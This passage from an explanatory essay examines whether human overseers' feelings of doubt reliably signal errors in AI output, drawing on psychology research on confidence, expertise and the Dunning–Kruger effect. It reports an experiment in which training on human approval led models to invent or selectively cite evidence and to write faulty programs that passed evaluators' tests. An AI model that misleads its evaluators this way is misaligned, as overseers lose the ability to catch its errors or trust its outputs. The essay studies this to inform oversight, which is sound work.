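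Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two small models, now several generations old. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and gave 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. These evaluators rated how confident they were that each output was correct, so the study directly measured their doubt about a model's errors.

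Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made evaluators approve the models' outputs more often. On the story questions, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after it. In a second version, which used a different model to predict the ratings, approval of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, approval of wrong outputs rose by 18 percentage points. Evaluators also became more likely to approve wrong outputs with high confidence. In the first version of the story task, 59% of all their verdicts after training were wrong, a higher error rate than random guessing would produce.

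Training changed the models' answers in ways that would quiet unease. The story model invented evidence or selected it to support a wrong answer. The programming model made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and it wrote faulty programs that passed all the evaluators' own tests. An evaluator who ran those tests would have had no failed test to point to, like the programmer with the hotel bookings.

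A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how typical this training was. They inspected the code and found that the story model was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings was given none of the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but not check whether the argument was true.

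Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the other story experiment or the programming experiment, or ask people to judge the new outputs. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

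Their criticism concerns how the models came to produce misleading answers, but the evaluators still approved more of them. So the original experiment remains good evidence that a model can learn to write wrong answers that cause less doubt, at least when its training rewards persuasion and cannot reward truth. But it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect, and its figures should not be applied to current models.

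### When is it reasonable to feel less doubt?

It is sensible to trust a system that is usually right, though most of these studies treat reduced doubt as a problem. Someone who answers 70% of questions correctly alone will do better by accepting every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best policy when the system is statistically better than the person. Marcoccia and colleagues used wrong advice because people who follow good advice may just be dividing the work efficiently.

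Unease can become less common overall and still predict error if it remains more common for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A new overseer feels uneasy about 40% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. If she rechecked every answer that made her uneasy, she would find 20 errors in 210 answers, or about 10%.

As she learns that the model is reliable, she needs stronger evidence before she feels uneasy. If her d' stays the same, she might now feel uneasy about 24% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. She would recheck 107 answers and find errors in 12 of them, or about 11%. She would miss more errors than before but do half as much rechecking, which may be worthwhile if the errors are minor.

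Now suppose the polished wording makes her equally calm about right and wrong answers, and she feels uneasy about 10% of each. She would recheck about 100 answers and find 5 errors, the same 5% rate she would get by choosing answers at random. She would feel uneasy about as often as in the previous case, so she could not tell from how often she felt it that her unease had stopped being useful.

By this standard, the film experiments show that people were far too confident, but they cannot show whether the AI's advice made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the trick-question experiments, people who consulted the assistant could tell the difference slightly, and much better when they had a reason to try. The reasoning-trace experiment had no group without AI, so its low AUROC figures may be due as much to the difficulty of the problems as to any effect of the assistant.

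Evaluators most clearly got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in the 2024 training experiment, where they made more mistakes after training although the models' accuracy had hardly changed. But about half of the story model's answers were wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. Such a test would also need enough wrong answers to show whether any remaining doubt is about those answers.

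## What happens to the feeling as tasks go beyond the overseer's knowledge?

Polished wording can mislead even an overseer who knows the subject. An overseer who doesn't know it has a more basic problem, because she can see less of the evidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. If a tax adviser goes from checking a model's answers about income tax to checking its answers about shipping law, some of the shipping answers will still feel wrong to her. How useful those feelings are depends on how much evidence of error she can still notice, and on whether she realises that she is noticing less of it.

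### A simple model of falling competence

Suppose that every answer gives the adviser some evidence that it is wrong, and that her unease rises with this evidence. For right answers, the amount of evidence follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong answers, the standard deviation is the same but the mean is d', the distance between the two groups.

These assumptions fix the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer makes her more uneasy than a randomly chosen right one. Draw one answer of each kind and subtract the evidence for the right one from the evidence for the wrong one. The difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is d' and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The wrong answer causes more unease whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

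AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

The last column of the table measures incremental validity. It gives the AUROC among only the answers she accepts, which we take to be all those below the midpoint between the two means.

| d' | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
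| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The feeling loses its value gradually. Given pairs of one right and one wrong answer, an adviser with a d' of only 0.5 would still feel more uneasy about the wrong one in 64 of 100 pairs. But most of that advantage comes from answers she rejects anyway. Among the answers she accepts, she would feel more uneasy about the wrong one in 58 of 100 pairs.

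In the bottom row, wrong answers look better to the overseer than right ones, for instance because the model's error agrees with a misconception she holds. If she rechecked the answers that made her most uneasy, she would find fewer errors than if she picked answers at random.

The figures in the last column also assume that her feeling uses exactly the same evidence as her verdict, with no added noise.

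### Frequency and calibration can change too

When the adviser moves to shipping law, d' may drop. She may also feel uneasy more or less often than before, and she may be wrong about what her unease now means.

Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers on each subject and 100 of them are wrong. On income tax her d' is 2, and she feels uneasy whenever the evidence of error is above 1. The other two rows show different ways shipping law might affect her.

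| | Wrong answers that cause unease | Right answers that cause unease | Error rate when uneasy | Error rate when calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax, d' = 2 | 84 of 100 | 143 of 900 | 37% | 2% |
| Shipping law, d' falls to 0.5 | 31 of 100 | 143 of 900 | 18% | 8% |
| Shipping law, d' still 2 but unease starts at 0 | 98 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 18% | 0.5% |

In both shipping rows, 18% of the answers that trouble her are wrong, so a manager who counted only how often her hunches were right could not tell the two cases apart. Yet they call for different responses. If she has become uneasy more readily, he can recheck only the answers that trouble her most and bring the error rate among them back to 37%. If her d' has fallen, this helps much less. Rechecking only the answers with evidence above 2 would raise the error rate among them to about 25%, but it would miss 93 of the 100 errors.

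If she does not notice that her d' has dropped, her calibration gets worse. She will treat each uneasy feeling as a 37% chance of error when it is really 18%, and waste some time rechecking. Her calm is more dangerous, because about one in 12 of the answers that leave her calm on shipping law is wrong, compared with one in 50 on income tax.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge can change how often people have a feeling without changing how well it discriminates. *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, a study of recognition memory, asked people which logos they had already seen during the experiment. Experts were more likely to say they had seen logos from their own field, whether or not the experiment had shown them, but their memory for these logos was no weaker than for others. They seem to have confused familiarity from ordinary life with familiarity from the experiment. When the test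 used new photographs, which experts could not have seen before the experiment, they recognised the ones from their own field better than the others.

A novice overseer's unease could become more or less frequent. Unfamiliar terms may make every answer seem slightly strange, or she may feel nothing because nothing in the answer conflicts with what she knows.

### Are less skilled people worse at spotting errors?

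The model assumes that d' falls as knowledge falls. The best-known argument for this is in Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They point out that recognising a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as writing one, so people who lack that knowledge should make more mistakes and notice fewer of them.

Kruger and Dunning tested students at Cornell University on humour, logic and grammar and asked how well they thought they had done. In the grammar study, 84 students answered 20 questions. The bottom quarter got 9.2 right on average but believed they had got 12.9. They scored at the 10th percentile but placed themselves at the 61st. The top quarter estimated their scores almost exactly (16.9, when the actual average was 16.4) but placed themselves at the 70th percentile when they were at the 89th. Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect.

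Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) object in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* that two facts confound the comparison. Most people think they are better than average. Self-estimates also correlate only weakly with scores, so the estimates of very low and very high scorers are both nearer the middle than their scores are.

The grammar study's own figures show how far these two facts go. The students' average estimate was the 68th percentile, and the correlation between estimate and score was 0.19. Suppose that everyone was equally bad at judging themselves, and that the estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentile points. The scores of a bottom quarter average about 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, so its members should place themselves at about

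68 − (1.27 × 0.19 × 20) ≈ 63

and the top quarter should place itself at about 73. The real figures were 61 and 70. General optimism and a weak correlation therefore produce nearly the whole pattern without any special deficit in the low scorers.

Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for signs of such a deficit that these two facts could not explain. If low scorers judged themselves less accurately, their self-estimates should be more scattered than other people's, or the line relating estimates to scores should bend. Among 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took a reasoning test, they found neither. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, questions how they converted the self-ratings into IQ points, which could affect the shape of the line. Rating one's general intelligence also differs from judging answers one has just given.

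*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) presents a model of the effect that uses no psychology. It relies on the fact that scores have limits, so someone at the very bottom can hardly underestimate themselves. The model fits the paper's data almost perfectly, but that doesn't rule out a real psychological deficit, because a model that includes one may predict much the same curve.

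In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) replies with evidence that avoids the statistical problem. In one study, researchers sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the exam score the students were estimating. The effect became smaller but did not disappear. In another study, 36 of 95 medical students failed a test of cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Only three of the 36 realised it beforehand, and only 17 did after watching themselves on video.

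A smaller part of the 1999 study is more relevant to oversight because it tested how well people judge others' work rather than their own. Several weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 lowest and 19 highest scorers and gave each five other students' tests to grade. The grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 for the high scorers and 0.37 for the low scorers. High scorers misjudged each test by 1.8 questions on average, and low scorers by 3.5. General optimism about oneself cannot explain this difference, because the students were judging other people.

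The groups were small, and a correlation across five tests is a rough measure. The students also gave verdicts rather than reporting feelings. Still, the result is direct evidence that people who know less are worse at finding mistakes in what they read. The low scorers' correlation was well above zero, so they still had some of that ability.

### A model in which judging depends on skill

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, tried to separate optimism from a real deficit. They model a person who estimates their own ability by using Bayes' rule to combine an initial expectation of that ability with beliefs about whether each answer was right.

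The chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly is

p = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the person's ability, β is the difficulty of the question, and g is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 with five options. People may be mistaken about whether they were right. Jansen and colleagues call the probability of such a mistake ε, so the chance that someone believes an answer was right is

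(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

When ε is 0, the person always knows whether an answer was right, and when it is 0.5, they are guessing. Low scorers overestimate themselves in this model even when ε is 0, because their starting expectation pulls their estimate upward. The test compares how well the model fits the data when ε is the same for everyone with how well it fits when ε falls as people's scores rise.

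Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 3,500 people in each. In both, the version in which ε depends on the score fitted better. In the best fits, ε falls from 0.5 for someone with no correct answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score in logic, and from 0.45 to 0.35 in grammar. If a person calls each of their answers right or wrong, and misjudges right and wrong answers equally often, their AUROC is 1 − ε. In logic, the AUROC would therefore rise from 0.50 for the lowest scorers to 0.65 for the highest.

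There is strong statistical evidence that ε varies with skill, but this link explains little of the variation in people's estimates of their scores. Letting ε vary with the score reduced the total squared error in predicting those estimates by about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. Optimism, weak evidence and differences between individuals explain far more. Jansen and colleagues also inferred ε from estimates of total scores, rather than measuring it by asking about individual answers. They note that changing another parameter, the spread of people's starting expectations, produces similar patterns.

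### When confidence does not fall with accuracy

An overseer who knew that her d' had dropped could ask for help or ignore her feelings, but research on confidence suggests that people often fail to notice the drop. They tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. In one experiment in *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* (1977), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Participants were right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%.

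The model of the tax adviser produces this effect if she always assumes that her d' is 2. Suppose half the answers are wrong and she puts her criterion at the midpoint. She then calculates her confidence in each verdict correctly, except that she uses 2 instead of her actual d'.

| Actual d' | Verdicts that are correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 89% |
| 2 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 78% |

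When the overseer's d' falls from 2 to 0.5, her accuracy drops by 24 points but her confidence drops by only 6. She feels less sure because fewer answers give her strong evidence either way, but she has no sign that the evidence itself has become less reliable.

Some of the hard–easy effect may be a statistical artifact, like some of the Dunning–Kruger effect. If researchers label questions hard because their own participants got them wrong, bad luck will have lowered accuracy on those questions without lowering confidence.

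A little learning can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) had people learn to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms, with feedback after each case. Complete beginners were not overconfident, but after only a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning attribute this to theories that people built on very little evidence. Confidence later levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved. An overseer who has read a few shipping contracts may therefore judge her own limits less well than a colleague who has read none, although she probably catches more errors. However, the study measured people's confidence in their own diagnoses, not their unease about an AI's work.

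People also seem to judge whether they know a particular thing by how much they think they know about the subject. Medical Xpress (2015) describes experiments by the psychologist Stav Atir and her colleagues, who asked people how well they knew certain terms, some of them invented. Those who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to say they knew financial terms that do not exist. The same happened in biology, literature, philosophy and geography. In one experiment, the researchers warned 49 participants that some terms would be made up, and the self-described experts still claimed to know more of the invented terms. An overseer who thinks she knows a lot about law might therefore feel less unease when a model invents a legal doctrine with a plausible name.

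Polyanskaya (2023), in *I know that I know. But do I know that I do not know?*, found a related bias with newly learned material. She analysed data from 48 students who had listened to or watched streams of syllables, sounds or images containing recurring groups of three. They then said whether each test sequence had been one of those groups and rated how sure they were. They were surer when they said yes than when they said no, so they were often more confident when they wrongly recognised a false sequence than when they correctly rejected one.

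In both listening tasks, people were less confident when they wrongly accepted a sequence than when they correctly accepted one, which is the kind of difference that incremental validity requires. With syllables on a screen, confidence did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Experts in their own field

Knowing a subject well does not guarantee a high d' on every error in it. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) tested biology and history graduate students on questions that contained false details from both subjects. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil. The forty-niners went to California in 1849 for gold, as any historian of the United States knows.

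The students noticed more of the false details in their own field than in the other, and they were less likely to repeat those errors later. But they still missed some, even when the experimenters bolded and underlined the false words, so they had probably not just skipped over them. Cantor and Marsh conclude that people often judge whether something is true by a shortcut, such as whether it seems to fit, without retrieving what they know. Even very familiar knowledge helps only if the reader compares it with the text.

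An employer therefore cannot infer an overseer's competence from her qualifications. A historian might have a d' of 3 for a wrong date that she stops to check and a much lower one for the same date in the middle of a smooth paragraph. Cantor and Marsh's result is about whether people noticed errors, so it doesn't show whether the experts felt any doubt about the ones they missed. In the trivia experiments with ordinary readers, most of the doubt was about false words that the readers noticed when they looked again.

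### Solving problems with a stronger model

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, studied people whose AI assistant was better at the task than most of them. Fernandes and Buschek also worked on the reasoning-trace experiment. Participants solved the same 20 law-school logic problems that Jansen and colleagues had used. For each problem, they had to send at least one message to ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a 2024 model now several generations behind. They rated their confidence in their own final answer after each problem and estimated their total score at the end.

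All 246 participants in the first study worked with AI. In the second, 245 worked with AI and 207 worked without it, and the researchers promised both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | Study 1, with AI | Study 2, with AI | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score, out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
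| Confidence in right answers, out of 100 | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers, out of 100 | 77 | 83 | 73 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, people using AI overestimated their scores as much as people working without it. The AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. Fernandes and colleagues emphasise that AI users greatly overestimated their scores, but their first study compared those users with Jansen and colleagues' unaided sample, which had overestimated by only 1.4 points. The second study's comparison is better because both groups took the same test under the same conditions.

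The AI also made no visible difference to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.62 is low but better than chance. In the table for accepted answers, it corresponds to an ideal overseer with a d' between 0.5 and 1. Since people's final answers were often the model's, the figure partly reflects whether they doubted its errors, though the researchers did not separately analyse the answers people took from the model.

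The most publicised finding, that the Dunning–Kruger effect vanished among people using AI, depends on how one defines the effect. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model with one parameter for general overestimation and another for noise, meaning how poorly people's estimates follow their skill. They defined the effect as requiring a noise value above 1. Without AI, the values were 1.78 in Jansen and colleagues' sample and 1.53 in the second study. With AI, they were 1.01 and 1.13, which could not be distinguished from 1. A simpler comparison still shows the usual pattern. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7.

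Scores with AI are also a poor guide to what the person knows. In the first study, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. If scores follow a normal curve, about six of 246 people like those in Jansen and colleagues' sample would be expected to score above 16 when working alone. The model probably failed the same few problems each time, and even people who might have solved them seem to have accepted its answers.

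For the same reason, the study cannot show whether unease is less informative in less competent overseers. When participants used AI, the AUROC of their confidence had almost no correlation with their scores (0.03 in the first study and 0.09 in the second). But a participant with a low score may have been a poor reasoner, or a good one who overruled the model at the wrong moments. Testing participants without AI first would have distinguished the two.

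Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that the pattern is flatter because people with AI judge themselves by the quality of what they produce instead of by what they understand. Weak and strong users produce similar answers, so they become similarly confident. This plausibly explains the differences between users, but it does not explain the overestimation itself, since people without AI overestimated just as much.

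Knowing about AI did not make up for not knowing the task. Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more in both studies (correlations of about 0.2). In the second study, their confidence was also somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. These correlations are weak and rely on self-reported knowledge, which Fernandes and colleagues warn may be inflated.

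People can also underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and their predictions were too low on average. The control group without AI underestimated by 0.9 of a question and the group with ordinary AI by 0.5, a difference too small to be reliable. The AUROC of their confidence, which measures how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, again not a reliable difference. This calculation left out everyone who got all six questions right or all six wrong, and with so few questions each person's figure is very rough. Still, both projects suggest that people can be about as good at sensing their own wrong answers with access to AI as without it.

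### Errors of a stronger model that people can still see

Models and people find different things hard, so a single scale of difficulty can't describe both. Even a model that is stronger than its overseer overall may make some mistakes that the overseer can recognize.

Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash their question about Monica's car. All three got it wrong, though anyone who remembered the car from the film could have corrected them. A model that solves advanced mathematics problems may also miscount the people in a photograph, an error almost anyone looking at the photograph could notice.

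The tax adviser may therefore be unable to judge a model's reading of a shipping treaty but able to see that it has misread a chart of cargo volumes in the same report. She can see the error only if she looks at the chart itself, not just the model's description of it.

The logic problems give another reason to doubt the single scale. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 out of 20, and 30 of the 207 people who worked without AI beat that score. Even an average participant may have been able to help. Unaided people solved about half the problems, so if they had also solved half of the six or so that the model missed, a perfect combination of their answers would have scored between 16 and 17. That estimate is probably too high, since the problems a model misses may often be hard for people too. In practice, people with the model did slightly worse than the model alone.

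An average AUROC can hide this unevenness. Suppose the adviser has a d' of 2 for a third of the model's errors and a d' of 0 for the rest. Her AUROC will be

(1/3 × 0.92) + (2/3 × 0.50) = 0.64

which is the same as if she had a d' of 0.5 for every error. But her unease would have a different meaning in the two cases. Take 1,000 answers again, 100 of them wrong, and look only at those that trouble her strongly, with evidence above 2.

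| | Wrong answers that trouble her strongly | Right answers that trouble her strongly | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| d' of 0.5 for every error | 7 | 20 | 25% |
| d' of 2 for a third of errors, 0 for the rest | 18 | 20 | 47% |

If an overseer can easily detect a third of the errors, her strong unease is worth acting on even when she mostly doesn't understand the subject. But her calm is not evidence that the other two thirds are absent.

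The mix of visible and hidden mistakes also changes as models improve. Developers are likely to hear first about the mistakes that users can see. Training can remove visible mistakes faster than hidden ones, as it did with the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If the third of the errors that the adviser can detect disappeared and the rest remained, her AUROC would fall from 0.64 to 0.50, even though her knowledge of shipping law had not changed.

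## Without the relevant knowledge, is the feeling random, informative or misleading?

A tax adviser with a d' of 0 on shipping law accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, but some answers will still make her uneasy. In the simple model of falling competence, her unease is uninformative because it is based on the same evidence as her verdicts. Real unease might instead draw on evidence that she doesn't use in her verdicts, which would make it informative. Or it might depend on whatever makes a wrong answer attractive, which would make it misleading. Psychologists have reported all three patterns, mostly in experiments on people's own answers.

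### When nothing distinguishes right from wrong

Suppose a model tells the adviser that a port handled 4,312 containers in March, when the true figure was 4,132. She cannot see the port's records, and both numbers are plausible. She might feel uneasy because she is tired or because the sentence is abrupt, but she would have felt the same about the true figure. Over many such answers, the AUROC of her unease would be 0.5.

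A reader who had never seen the photographs could not use common knowledge to spot the errors in Zhu and colleagues' false picture descriptions. The wording might still provide a cue if the model writes differently when it lacks a fact, for instance more vaguely. Even a reader who knew nothing about the subject could then react to it.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, describes an experiment in which confidence was uninformative. He gave 41 psychology students 105 two-choice general knowledge questions. On 57 of the questions, neither answer had a clear majority, and the students were right 53% of the time. Their average confidence on these questions was 65% when they were right and 64% when they were wrong. The gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04, not significantly different from zero. Yet the students did not rate these answers as guesses,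 which would have been 50% on their scale.

Confidence also seems to become less informative as people know less. In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, people who scored poorly on a knowledge test had fairly low confidence in all their answers, including the right ones. Their confidence was a weaker guide to which answers were right than the confidence of people who scored well. The low scorers were not especially overconfident, so a person can be suitably modest about a subject and still be unable to tell which of their answers are wrong.

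### Confidence that is better than the verdict

Some people with damage to the visual cortex can classify objects they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reported the reverse in people who answered no better than chance but were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

The analysis combined eight experiments with 450 student volunteers. The students memorised 15 or 16 strings of letters, seeing each one three times for five seconds. They thought this was a memory task, but the strings followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules about the order of the letters. The experimenters then told them that there were rules and showed them 60 or 64 new strings, half of which followed the same grammar and half a different one. For each string, the students said whether it obeyed the rules and rated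 their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

Scott and colleagues needed students whose verdicts were truly no better than chance. They could not simply pick those with low scores on the whole test, because some of them would just have been unlucky. They therefore selected students by their early answers and analysed their later ones. They first tried selecting people with a d' of 0 or less in the first half, but this group had a d' of 0.20 in the second half. Selecting on the first three quarters worked better, leaving 33 students with an average d' of −0.06 in the last quarter.

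In that last quarter, these students were right 50% of the time when they had some confidence and 42% of the time when they said they were guessing. The d' of their confidence ratings (type-2 d') was 0.23, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.56. This did not differ significantly from the result for the 165 students who had performed above chance.

Oddly, confident answers were no better than chance, and the whole effect came from guesses that were worse than chance. Scott and colleagues suggest that some unconscious process detected errors and then lowered confidence. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the confidence variable would then contain information that the decision variable lacked.

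The way students were selected makes the result less certain. The researchers based the selection on three quarters of the strings only after using one half had failed, and the true d' of the selected group could have been as high as 0.18. They also left out 252 of the 450 students, because the calculations needed at least one answer of every type in the last quarter. That quarter had only 15 or 16 strings, and the p-value for the main result was .028, so the result could also be partly due to chance.

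Simulations made two other explanations unlikely. Scott and colleagues first simulated students who couldn't tell the strings apart, but whose evidence varied more for one type of string than for the other. Only 1% of runs produced a type-2 d' of 0.23 or more. They then simulated students with a real d' of 0.46 whose criterion shifted a lot between strings. The measured d' fell to zero in only 0.2% of runs.

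Even if the effect is real, it appeared in students who had some relevant information from about four minutes of studying strings that obeyed the rules. The adviser might be in a similar position if she had once skimmed some shipping contracts. If she had never seen any, the experiment would give little reason to expect her unease to help.

### Sensing a link without finding it

The words "salt", "deep" and "foam" are all linked to "sea", while "dream", "ball" and "book" have no such word in common. *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process* (Zander, Horr and colleagues, 2015) describes how Bowers and colleagues used sets like these to study intuition in 1990. People could tell linked sets from unlinked ones better than chance, even when they could not name the linking word. *On the speed of intuition* (Bolte and Goschke, 2005) reports two experiments in which people could do this even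 when they had to respond within about 1.5 seconds.

*A fluency-affect intuition model* (Topolinski, 2009) offers an explanation. Reading "salt" slightly activates many related words in memory, including "sea". Reading "deep" adds a little to the activation of "sea", which makes "foam" easier to process. The unexpected ease causes a brief, faint pleasure, which the reader takes as a sign that the words belong together.

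Reaction times support the first steps of this explanation. In an experiment Topolinski describes, people checked whether all three words in a set were real words, without knowing that some sets had a link. They were 57 milliseconds faster when the words were linked. Zander and colleagues had people read three linked words and then decide whether another string of letters was a word. They took 759 milliseconds on average if it was the linking word and 801 if it was an unrelated word. The advantage disappeared if the string came 1.2 seconds later. In another experiment Topolinski reports, it also disappeared when people deliberately searched for the link.

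These feelings depend on a lot of stored knowledge. The participants knew all the words, including the linking word they failed to retrieve in time, and had learned the associations between them over many years. Their failure is a slip rather than a mistake under Shalgi and Deouell's distinction. The adviser might likewise sense a conflict with a rule she once learned and cannot recall, but this mechanism would not help her with a rule she had never encountered.

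The feeling may reflect how the visible words relate to each other rather than whether a hidden word links them. *The language of intuition* (2020) examined thematic relations, which connect things that occur in the same situation, such as a dog and a leash. In three earlier data sets, thematic relations between pairs of words predicted more than half of the variation in how often people judged a set of words to be linked. When the researchers varied thematic relations separately from whether a linking word existed, people's judgements depended on the thematic relations.

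This is a problem for oversight because language models are very good at putting related words together. A false answer about shipping law can mention vessels, cargo and insurers as naturally as a true one. If a sense of fit comes from how the words relate, both answers will seem equally coherent, and the false one won't cause more unease.

### When the popular answer is wrong

In a 1975 experiment by Koriat, people seemed to have accurate feelings about something they knew nothing about. They matched pairs of opposites from foreign languages, some of which they had never heard of, with English pairs. For example, they decided which of "tuun" and "luk" meant "deep" and which meant "shallow". They were right 58% of the time, perhaps because languages share some associations between sound and meaning. Their confidence was also informative. They were right 54% of the time when they called the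 answer a wild guess and 66% of the time when they were most confident.

Koriat realised that the right match was usually also the popular one, so confidence might be following popularity. In a second experiment, published in 1976, he included many pairs that most people were likely to match wrongly. On those pairs, people were more confident in wrong matches than in right ones. He calls this the consensuality principle, which says that confidence follows how many people share an answer, whether or not it is right.

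His 2008 experiment with general knowledge questions found the same pattern.

| Questions | Number | Gamma between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most people chose the right answer | 35 | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 |
| Most people chose the wrong answer | 13 | −0.24 |

Students who got more questions right overall showed the same reversal as those who got fewer right. Speed may help explain the reversal, because students answered faster when they chose the popular answer, even if it was wrong, and were more confident in fast answers on all three types of question.

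*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) collected 16 experiments on memory, perception, general knowledge and predicting other people's choices. In all of them, people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong on ordinary items, and the reverse was true on misleading items. In most of the experiments, Koriat sorted the items afterwards by how people had answered, but five came from other researchers who had identified the misleading items in advance. One of these items was the false claim that Lima is west of Miami, which seems right to people who picture South America directly south of North America.

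### How a sample of considerations produces the reversal

*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) explains the pattern as a sampling process. Each question brings to mind a few considerations from a pool that most people share. These can be facts, associations or vague hunches, and each favours one of the two answers. People choose the answer that most of their considerations favour, and they are more confident when more of those considerations agree.

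Suppose 70% of the pool favours one answer and each person draws seven considerations at random. The table shows how often each result occurs.

| Considerations that agree with the chosen answer | Person chooses the popular answer | Person chooses the unpopular answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.2% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 24.7% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 9.7% |
| Total | 87.4% | 12.6% |

Of the people who choose the popular answer, 38% have at least six considerations on their side, compared with only 3% of those who choose the unpopular answer. The same feelings of confidence on this question give an AUROC of 0.79 if the popular answer is right and 0.21 if it is wrong. People's confidence doesn't depend on which answer is true, so they can't tell which case they are in.

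If the pool of considerations is evenly divided, both answers are equally popular and, on average, equally well supported, so the AUROC is 0.5. The same process can therefore make confidence informative, random or misleading, depending on which answer, if either, most of the considerations support.

The sample size of seven is partly a guess. When Koriat asked people to list reasons for and against each answer, they gave only about three per question, and he assumed they had others they couldn't put into words. The model also gives every consideration the same weight, although one firmly remembered fact should outweigh several hunches. It predicts larger effects than Koriat measured, but in the same direction.

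### Persuasive errors and surprising truths

A persuasive error is one that most overseers accept. In Koriat's terms, accepting it is the popular answer, but the wrong one. Models can learn such errors from common misconceptions in their training text, and training on human approval can make errors more persuasive. Studies that use ordinary trivia questions, which most people answer correctly, will therefore overstate how useful unease is against these errors.

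Koriat's 2018 paper also reports an experiment with equal numbers of questions most people got right and questions most people got wrong. The average confidence ratings show what might happen among the outputs an overseer accepts.

| | Popular answer is right | Popular answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose the popular answer | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| People who chose the unpopular answer | 64.9% | 66.6% |

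People who chose a popular wrong answer were almost as confident as people who chose a popular right one. If the same holds for AI output, overseers will feel about as calm accepting a persuasive error as accepting an ordinary right answer. Unease would then be close to random among these accepted outputs, rather than misleading.

The feeling could become misleading if the overseer also accepts some surprising truths, right answers that most people would reject. People tend to be less confident when they choose an unpopular answer. Suppose the adviser calmly accepts ten persuasive errors and hesitantly accepts ten surprising truths about shipping law. If she rechecks only the ten answers that made her uneasy, she will find no errors.

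### A test among overseers at chance

Researchers could find out which of the three patterns applies to AI output by studying overseers whose verdicts are at chance and checking whether their unease is positively related, negatively related or unrelated to error. Suppose such an overseer judges 100 wrong and 100 right outputs and accepts 60 of each. The table shows possible results for her unease about the accepted outputs.

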